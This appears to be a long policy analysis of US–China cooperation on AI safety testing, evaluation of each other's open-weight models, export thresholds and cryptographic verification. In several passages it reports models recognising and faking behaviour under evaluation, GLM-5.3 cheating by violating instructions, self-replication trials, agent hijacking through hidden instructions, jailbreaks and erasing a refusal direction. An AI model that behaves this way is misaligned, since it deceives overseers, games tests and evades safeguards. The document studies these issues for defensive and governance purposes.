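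The 2026 edition added a fourth area, preparing society for accidents and misuse that aren't prevented. It also extended the areas of mutual interest to shared incident reporting, common standards for identifying AI agents, and hardware that could verify whether a developer was keeping its commitments. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, none of which appeared in the 2025 list. That is an improvement on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which had no reviewers from Chinese companies. Neither Singapore list includes anyone from a US federal agency, so the US government has no obvious part in the consensus.

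The agreement between the Singapore Consensus and the study by Bucknall and colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two are not fully independent. Both editions of the Consensus cite the study as evidence of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on all three documents. The 2026 contributors also say they don't all agree on which research should come first.

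Siddiqui and colleagues used different evidence, though Siddiqui also co-led the Bucknall study. They marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, then graded how closely the two countries' positions matched. The match was strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two of the researchers graded each topic separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate how often their initial grades matched, so readers can't tell how much the grades depend on judgment.

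Agreement between the US and China was strongest on fairly mild subjects. Both want AI systems to be reliable and users to have information about them. Both also want to use AI to improve safety, for instance by finding software flaws, and to consult industry and outside experts. Agreement was only moderate on dangerous abilities, model evaluations and cybersecurity, and weak on risk assessments and on requiring developers to disclose information.

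The differences within the moderate group would matter to anyone designing a joint test. The criterion in American documents was whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than an internet search does. The Chinese institute CAICT listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to name a poison would pass a Chinese test of that kind, but it might still help a trained chemist with the difficult steps if the request sounded innocent.

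Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and that engineers develop standards for ordinary product safety through bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation. They also suggested including Chinese companies in an industry effort to label AI-generated content. These proposals don't match the Bucknall ratings very well, because tests for dangerous abilities are among the riskier things to share, even if both governments want them.

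### Practical candidates

A shared definition of an AI incident is a good place to start, because the incident channel needs one and neither side has to reveal a model to write it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before it is reported, and what the report should contain. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret.

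Two teams could test a draft definition of a serious case on cases that are already public. They would need to leave out disputed accusations of state-sponsored hacking. Suppose each team reads the same 100 cases and marks 70 as serious, and the teams give the same answer on 80. Two teams marking 70 cases at random would agree on about 58, so these teams agree on about 22 more cases than expected by chance, roughly half of the possible 42. They could use the 20 cases on which they disagree to find which words in the definition to fix.

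Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the company typically explains how its AI could lead to catastrophe, sets "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and describes how it will make sure it follows its own rules. If a system crosses a red line, the company is supposed to stop and find a way to make it safe before continuing.

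The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) introduced them as an extension of existing company policies such as Anthropic's, so the Chinese and American documents share a source. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. One biological red line is making harmful agents easier to obtain and spread, which testers check for with public sets of biology questions.

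*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in the laboratory's own tests. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none reached that zone for cyberattacks. These results are from July 2025, long before the models that now worry both governments.

The framework also suggests that Chinese thinking has changed since April 2024, when Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. They found little Chinese concern about persuasion as a dangerous ability and only weak agreement on risk assessment. About 15 months later, a state-backed Chinese laboratory was assessing models for persuasion and several other severe risks.

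*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.ai, adapts the Shanghai approach to open-weight models. It keeps the same red and yellow lines but argues that pre-release tests should trigger warnings earlier, because a developer can't add a filter or close an account once the weights are public. How much earlier depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. The framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release makes worse, because Tse, Galeev and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

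American researchers contributed to this work without anyone sharing a private model. FAR.AI, an American research group, co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai that informed the document. Stephen Casper of Harvard, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, commented on a draft.

The most useful way to compare developers' frameworks would be to apply them to the same hypothetical case. The organisers could describe a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, then ask each developer what its framework would require. One developer might add a filter and release the model, while another might withhold the weights. That difference matters more than whether both frameworks contain the words "red line". But the answers wouldn't bind anyone, and Bengio and colleagues note that some companies revised their frameworks after models crossed earlier thresholds.

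**Standards for protecting weights.** Neither government wants criminals to steal a frontier model. Siddiqui and colleagues found this concern in the Biden administration's executive order and a report by the Chinese company Tencent. Bucknall and colleagues propose shared standards for storing weights and for letting an outsider check that the protection works, while each developer keeps its security arrangements secret. Countries already do something similar for encryption equipment through ISO.

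Working together on securing model weights is difficult because each country's spies may want to steal the other's models. RAND, an American research organisation, has published five levels of security for weights, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. The two sides could probably work together on the levels meant to stop criminals, because a hospital or power company benefits from these wherever the model was built, but they are unlikely to help each other with the top level. Chinese companies may also care less about securing weights, since they publish those of most of their best models, although they still have unreleased models to protect.

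The two sides can do theoretical research together because mathematics requires no access to either side's models, and the results are normally published. Some of this research concerns testing. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by the number of trials). But this assumes that the trials resemble real use, which fails if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them. Researchers in both countries could work on this problem together using only mathematics.

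Other theorists study whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one approach, called *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Theorists try to prove when the honest side has the advantage. Song and colleagues also include *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a system meets a written specification. Bucknall and colleagues consider its current methods badly underdeveloped for language models. Theory is among the safest subjects for joint work, but much of it is far from helping a company decide whether to release a model.

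### Parallel testing, step by step

A more immediate option is for each country to test its own models with a method that both understand. This fits what Sheehan (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities could be among the most valuable results of the two countries' talks. If the technical details prove too sensitive, he suggests discussing the general approach instead.

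Such a test would have four steps.

1. **Agree on a threat and a test.** The teams choose one specific danger, such as a model copying itself to another computer. They write the tasks, decide what counts as success, and fix the time, tools and number of attempts that each model gets.
2. **Calibrate on a shared model.** Both teams download the same open-weight model and run the test on it. If their scores differ, they compare logs until they know why.
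3. **Test at home.** Each team runs the test on its own country's models, including closed or unreleased ones if the developers agree. No weights cross the border.
4. **Exchange summary scores.** Each side reports how its models did, with the margin of error. It could reveal even less by reporting only whether a model passed an agreed level.

The calibration step is meant to catch software differences like the ones behind the international network's mismatched scores for Llama 3.1.

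Suppose the test has 200 questions, and on the shared model the American team records 82 correct answers (41 percent) and the Chinese team records 86 (43 percent). Each score has a *standard error*, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance with a different set of 200 questions. For a score of 41 percent, this is the square root of 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 points, and the other score's is nearly the same. To get the standard error of the difference, the teams square both figures, add them and take the square root, which gives about 5 points. The scores differ by only 2 points, so the two setups agree within the variation expected by chance.

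The setups could still differ. The usual 95 percent range is about two standard errors either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in one direction to 12 in the other. To narrow the margin to 3 points either way, the teams would need about 2,100 questions, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

The two teams can get a more precise comparison from the same 200 questions by matching their results question by question. Suppose both teams recorded a correct answer on 76 questions, only the American team did on 6, and only the Chinese team did on 10. Their results then differ on just 16 questions, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points. The totals could still have been 82 and 86 if the results had differed on 60 questions, but that would mean something in the setups or the model's answers was varying a lot. Neither side gives anything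 up by sharing these results, because the model is already public.

Suppose each team then tests its own country's models, and the two sides have agreed that any model scoring above 50 percent needs extra safeguards. The best American model scores 68 percent, clearly above the threshold. The best Chinese model scores 55 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval is about 48 to 62, so its true score could be just under 50. The teams should decide before they see any results whether a model in this position needs the safeguards, because afterwards each side will know which answer suits it.

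### What matching scores can't rule out

Shared test questions can leak into a model's training data, because each team needs a copy to test its own models. If a model that would otherwise score 41 percent has seen 40 of the 200 questions in training and gets them all right, its score rises to about 53 percent. A developer has little reason to cheat this way on a test of dangerous abilities, since the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The temptation is much greater on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because there the leak makes the model look safer. The teams could write new questions for each round and keep them away from the people who train models, but each side would have to take the other's word that it had done so.

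**Weak prompting.** Calibration shows that both teams can get similar results from the shared model, but not that they tried equally hard with their own. A team might spend a month finding the best instructions for the shared model and only an afternoon on a new one, whose low score would then reflect the lack of effort. The two sides can't simply pool their best techniques, which Song and colleagues consider too sensitive to share.

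A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British testing group, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that the results weren't reliable evidence of its real behaviour. Chinese researchers have studied the same problem under the name "evaluation faking", according to Bengio and colleagues. A test could therefore calibrate perfectly on a shared model that is too weak to recognise it, while a newer, unshared model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

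A laboratory could report a false result by testing last year's model, leaving a safety filter switched on or making up the number. No one could detect this from a score of 55 percent alone; that would take evidence from the model or the computers that ran it. Agreement on the shared model would not help, because a laboratory that intends to lie about its own model has good reason to do the calibration honestly.

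Parallel testing is much better at catching honest mistakes than lies. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't think American officials should take Chinese assurances on trust. A team that has run a difficult test can explain which tasks failed, what broke and what it would change next time. Those details are harder to invent than a percentage, but a competent laboratory could run the test properly and still report the wrong model's score.

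## What can each side learn from models the other has already released?

When one side has published a model's weights, the other can test the model directly instead of relying on reported scores. American and Chinese researchers already do this with each other's models, without any agreement between their governments and usually without asking the developer.

### One file in two laboratories

Two teams that download a released model can compare hashes to confirm they have the same weights, so any difference in their results must come from chance or from how they ran the model.

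The weights also allow experiments that an API does not. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open-weight chat models, some American and some Chinese, on harmful and harmless requests and recorded their internal activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to find a pattern associated with refusal. Adding this pattern made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful ones, which showed that the safety training of companies in both countries had the same weakness.

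Z.ai's recent models offer a similar opportunity. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2. The two differ only in *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's cyber skills advanced faster than the company expected at this stage. Anyone with both sets of weights can look for what changed inside the model.

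Some groups that can download a model lack the hardware to run it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Retraining it would take several times more memory. Few university groups have this much hardware, so researchers will probably continue to do much of the detailed work on smaller models.

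### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since September 2025.

| Model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
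| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Well behind American models at cyberattacks |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Best open-weight model at cyberattacks, about four months behind |

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent.

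Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. In the statement NIST published with them, he described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the weights and accused it of turning open science into a security scare. The absence of spyware doesn't refute the jailbreak result, since a model can be easy to misuse without it. But CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Chinese engineer could reasonably see that as political.

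The later evaluations are more technical. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. To prepare much as a real attacker would, the testers tried 31 public attacks on a practice set, then measured the most effective ones on a separate test set. Z.ai hadn't reported any results of its own for this kind of test, so CAISI's evaluation gave it a free security assessment, even though the US government had put the company on the Entity List.

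The Kimi K3 evaluation used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 didn't complete a full attack on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's score must therefore reflect credit for partial progress. In the simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

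CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier in cyber skills, a smaller gap than Epoch AI estimated in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This result doesn't fit the worry that an agency whose minister wants American AI to win will make Chinese models look worse than they are.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers can do the same with American open-weight models. Fudan University's self-replication experiment used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The Llama model copied itself in half of the trials and the Qwen model in 90 percent. Because both models' weights were public, the researchers could put each model on a computer with its own files and see whether it would start a working copy. They could not have done this with a model available only through an API.

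The broadest Chinese effort is Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI tested the models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scored each model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards separately, then combined the two scores into a risk index, so a very capable model can get a low index if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

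Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen in all four areas. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, rated these two leading American model families among the safest, which makes it hard to dismiss its platform as propaganda. However, the index depends on how much weight Concordia AI gives to safeguards, and an attacker who gets past them can use a model's full capability.

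Concordia AI's platform also provides less information about the best American models than CAISI can get about Chinese ones. Concordia AI can't have had the weights of closed GPT and Claude models, so it could only test their answers. Chinese researchers who want to study the internals of an American model have to choose something like OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 or Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier.

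### A Chinese finding repeated abroad

GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of researchers in one country checking a safety-relevant finding from the other. When Z.ai launched the model on 14 August, it reported a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on another test, CyberGym, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

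American testers published results for GLM-5.3 within about a month of the release of its weights. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 completed attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent), and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, announced in April, did so in 56 of 410 (14 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by four months, and four months before August is also April. The two testers therefore placed GLM-5.3 at roughly the same level.

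Japan's AI safety institute, a member of the international network, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), which matches Z.ai's claim of a doubling. The claim that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos 5 looks much weaker, since CAISI still found a gap between GLM-5.3 and the American frontier.

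Outsiders also found behavior that Z.ai's headline scores left out. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but also violate its instructions. A tester who counts only correct answers would record such cheating as skill.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. They acknowledge that the model can help defenders. Because GLM-5.3's weights are published, a sceptical team in Beijing can check Anthropic's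 figures for it by repeating the attacks on its own machines. The team would have more trouble checking the results for Claude, whose weights are not public.

### What released models can't show

Released models are usually weaker than the best unreleased ones, and some dangers appear only as models improve. In July, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed no full attacks on ExploitBench, but two months later GLM-5.3 completed dozens. Researchers who had examined only the first two models could have concluded that open-weight models lacked this ability.

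A published model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to misuse by skilled attackers, who can train the refusals away. To assess that risk, it is more important to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, so the testers had little need to remove them.

Testing a released model reveals little about the safety of versions that others have retrained. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Researchers therefore need to state exactly which file they tested.

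### Applying China's thresholds

The Chinese draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Developers often publish a model's size but rarely the number of operations used to train it. That number is commonly estimated by multiplying 6 by the number of *active* parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) and by the number of pieces, or *tokens*, in the training data.

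DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The best available guide to GLM-5.3 is GLM-5, the first model in the series, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 7 × 10^24 operations.

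Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate, but it is probably below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the model would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. That is a fifth of its total parameters, whereas the earlier Kimi K2 used about 3 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Estimated operations, before post-training | Would the draft restrict a new model like it? |
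|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Probably well below 10^26 | Yes, because of its size |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 9 × 10^24 | Only if it ranks in the top ten |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably about 0.7 trillion | About 7 × 10^24 | Only if it ranks in the top ten, or if the items on cyber tools cover it |

None of the three would need a licence now, because their weights are already public and the draft exempts public technology. A new model like Kimi K3 would need one, but the licence would be automatic for an open release. Whether new models like the other two would need one would depend on whether they ranked in the top ten. GLM-5.3 was level with Kimi K3 on one widely used index in August, so it may well have been in the top ten then. Any of the three would also need a licence if its developer had used what China classes as important data, which outsiders can't determine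 from the weights.

The size threshold is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large as GLM-5.3 seems to be, but GLM-5.3 is much better at building cyberattacks. GLM-5.3's predecessor had the same base model and was far less skilled, so neither the parameter count nor the number of operations used to train the base model would have revealed the improvement. The ranking could identify such a model, but only if it includes cyber skills.

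### What the draft would change for researchers

Very little would change at first. On 22 October, less than a week after the registration duty began, the state media account 玉渊谭天 said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The word "obtained" makes the process sound more like approval than the official notice does. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later.

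Chinese leaders have also continued to support open models. Webster's *Will China crack down on open weight models* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in July that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". At that month's World AI Conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that this consensus may be less durable than they think. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, describes a government that wants to spread its models but worries about what they can do. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting the outflow of models continue while making clear that it can stop it.

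If Beijing did stop open-weight releases, safety research would suffer in particular, because the draft restricts sending weights abroad but not API access. American researchers would then have roughly the same access to Chinese models as Chinese researchers have to closed American ones, except that American companies also deny Chinese customers API access.

The government could also favour some countries. 央视新闻 reported that the ministry's spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the United States is unlikely to join. The spokesperson also said that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated, but outdated technologies would be of limited help to people trying to anticipate AI's dangers.

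### American proposals to keep Chinese models out

Some American politicians want to limit American use of Chinese models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology and joint AI research with Chinese organisations. A narrower bill that June, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have kept federal agencies from using Chinese AI, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), the debate revived in July 2026 after the launch of Kimi K3, when the growing use of Chinese models abroad alarmed officials in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3.

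These proposals would affect safety research very differently. Keeping a Chinese model off government computers protects official data and would barely hinder researchers if testers are exempt. A ban on importing the weights could make it illegal for US researchers to check whether GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Anthropic thinks, while criminals and researchers in other countries would still have them.

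*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) makes this argument and adds that a ban would undo delicate progress in safety talks with Beijing. It also points out that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that month. A company under attack may prefer to run a model on its own machines so that it doesn't have to send its security logs to anyone.

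Dependence is a better argument for a ban. If American hospitals build their systems on Chinese models, an undiscovered backdoor could affect thousands of hospitals, and researchers can't yet reliably prove that a model has none. This is a good reason to keep such models out of critical systems, and also a reason to let more researchers examine them.

### Should open-weight models come first in the bilateral talks?

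In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, argued that the two governments should begin with open-weight models. Their reason was that researchers anywhere can inspect these models and check whether they comply with a standard, so neither side has to trust the other blindly. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a serious accident could turn the public in either country against these models. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts, which could later draft shared standards for high-risk models.

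Each side can check the other's open-weight models only after they are published. Until then, the models are as secret as closed ones, and afterwards nobody can recall them. Inspectors could therefore prove that a developer had broken a standard only once the damage was hard to undo. To prevent such a release, the two sides would have to rely on the developer's own tests or find a way to check those tests beforehand.

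Loke and Casper warn that both sides may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards". China has particular reason to suspect the United States of doing so. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, releasing models lets developers around the world improve them, which partly offsets American restrictions on chips. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a limit on dangerous releases would mainly restrict Chinese companies and leave closed American models untouched. If an American delegation proposed such a limit while Congress debated a ban and the Commerce Department tightened chip controls, it would have trouble persuading China that safety was its only motive.

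This objection is strong against limits on release but much weaker against joint work on testing, because Chinese institutions already accept that open models need tests. Loke and Casper note that China's Cyberspace Administration has urged developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Z.ai itself decided on the two-week delay for GLM-5.3 and helped write a framework that calls for earlier warnings before open releases.

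As a first project, both governments could therefore run a common test on GLM-5.3 and an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, and publish the results together. Including an American model would ease some of the suspicion and give Chinese testers a reason to take part. The two sides could then discuss how long a developer should test a model before publishing its weights, using Z.ai's two weeks as a starting point.

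## Can safety claims be checked without handing over the model?

Engineers can already confirm some narrow claims about a model whose weights stay secret. In one recent experiment, they did this for a 400-billion-parameter model, using a single chip. But nobody has built a system that a rival government could rely on for a frontier model. The cryptography is more developed than the other parts of the problem.

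Suppose a company says, "The model we deployed is the one that passed this test." A foreign government that wanted to rely on this claim would need to know which model the company meant, whether the test ran as agreed, and whether customers are getting the same model. It would also want to know whether the company is running another model it never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly divides the problem into checking what a country declares and looking for anything it has left out. The paper adds that a verified test result can still be useless if the test doesn't measure the danger.

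### Fixing which model is meant

A developer can tie its safety claims to a specific model by publishing a *cryptographic commitment*. The simplest version is a hash of the weights, which keeps the weights secret. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, so the developer can't later swap in another model and claim it was the original.

A hash function turns the weights of a model of any size into a string of about 64 characters. The other side has to trust only its mathematics. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 23 minutes.

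A commitment doesn't show that the model is safe or in use. It also goes out of date quickly, because a company that retrains its model every few weeks has a new hash and, strictly speaking, an untested model each time.

### Running the test in a sealed computer

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, listing the hashes of what it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves in Amazon's cloud to check a claim almost identical to the company's claim above.

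The developer sends the encrypted model weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and marking code. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Customers then use the model through another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the public record. Each answer comes with an attestation.

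This would keep the secret questions from the developer, so they couldn't leak into training data as they could in parallel testing. The auditor would also learn very little about the model. A score given as a whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits of information, while Kimi K3's weights take up about 11 trillion bits.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an ordinary AI chip produced 202. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave itself. Most of the extra cost arose because Amazon's enclaves had no AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in enclaves to bring the overhead down to as little as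 five times, but note that such enclaves could not yet span several chips, which a frontier model needs.

Trust is a bigger problem than cost. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. A Chinese developer would be trusting an American company with its weights, and a Chinese inspector would be trusting it with the result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test in enclaves from several makers, so that each side can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. This makes the result more credible, but it also makes the weights less safe, because they leak if any one enclave is broken.

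A neutral facility would rely on guards, locked rooms and duplicate computers instead of trust in one manufacturer. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have checked. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written with a US–China agreement in mind, gives a more detailed plan. It puts three small computer clusters inside the developer's own data centre, so that the weights never leave. The developer's side, the inspecting side and a third party each trust a different cluster. The three clusters receive the same material and do the same calculation, and nothing leaves the room unless their results agree.

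The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Nobody has built this facility, so its cost has not been measured. The draft's target cost for the whole monitoring system is under 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1 percent.

### Proving the arithmetic

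A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a process in which the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

The main idea is easier to see with small numbers. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports 19, 22, 43 and 50. An inspector picks a number, say 10, and combines the reported answers using its powers:

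19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539

The inspector can also get this total directly from the inputs, without doing the full multiplication:

(1 + 3 × 100)(5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100)(7 + 8 × 10) = 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539

If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, the totals would differ. But a server that knew the inspector would pick 10 could report 53 and 49 in place of 43 and 50, and the two errors would cancel. The inspector therefore has to choose the number after the server has committed to its answers, and from a range so large that a lucky match is practically impossible.

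For large tables with 4,096 rows and columns each, Wang's version of this method cuts the number of conditions to prove from roughly 69 billion to 34 million. Zero-knowledge systems then disguise the numbers so that the inspector can confirm the totals match without seeing the weights.

The developer uses the weights, the prompt and the answer to generate a proof, then gives the inspector the answer and the proof. The main attraction for rival states is that the inspector doesn't have to trust anyone's chips, only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, which it can write itself.

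Proofs used to be far too slow for this, but they have improved quickly. The table shows three systems, each running on one chip, though the chips are not all the same kind. *A system overview* gives the figures for zkLLM, from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the figures for the other two and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Tokens processed per second | Hides the weights? |
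|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active | 111 | Yes |

These speeds aren't strictly comparable. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, whereas by default a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token stretch. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, which matters in a safety test because the dangerous part may come at the end.

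With Sable, proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. A 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents to prove, so a test with 1,000 such requests would cost about $64, which a government could easily afford, and take one chip 26 hours. Proving every reply a company gives its customers would be far too expensive, since it would multiply the company's computing needs by more than 40. Long tests are also difficult. The longest text Solberg proved had 16,384 tokens, and an AI agent can use far more than that in one attempted cyberattack.

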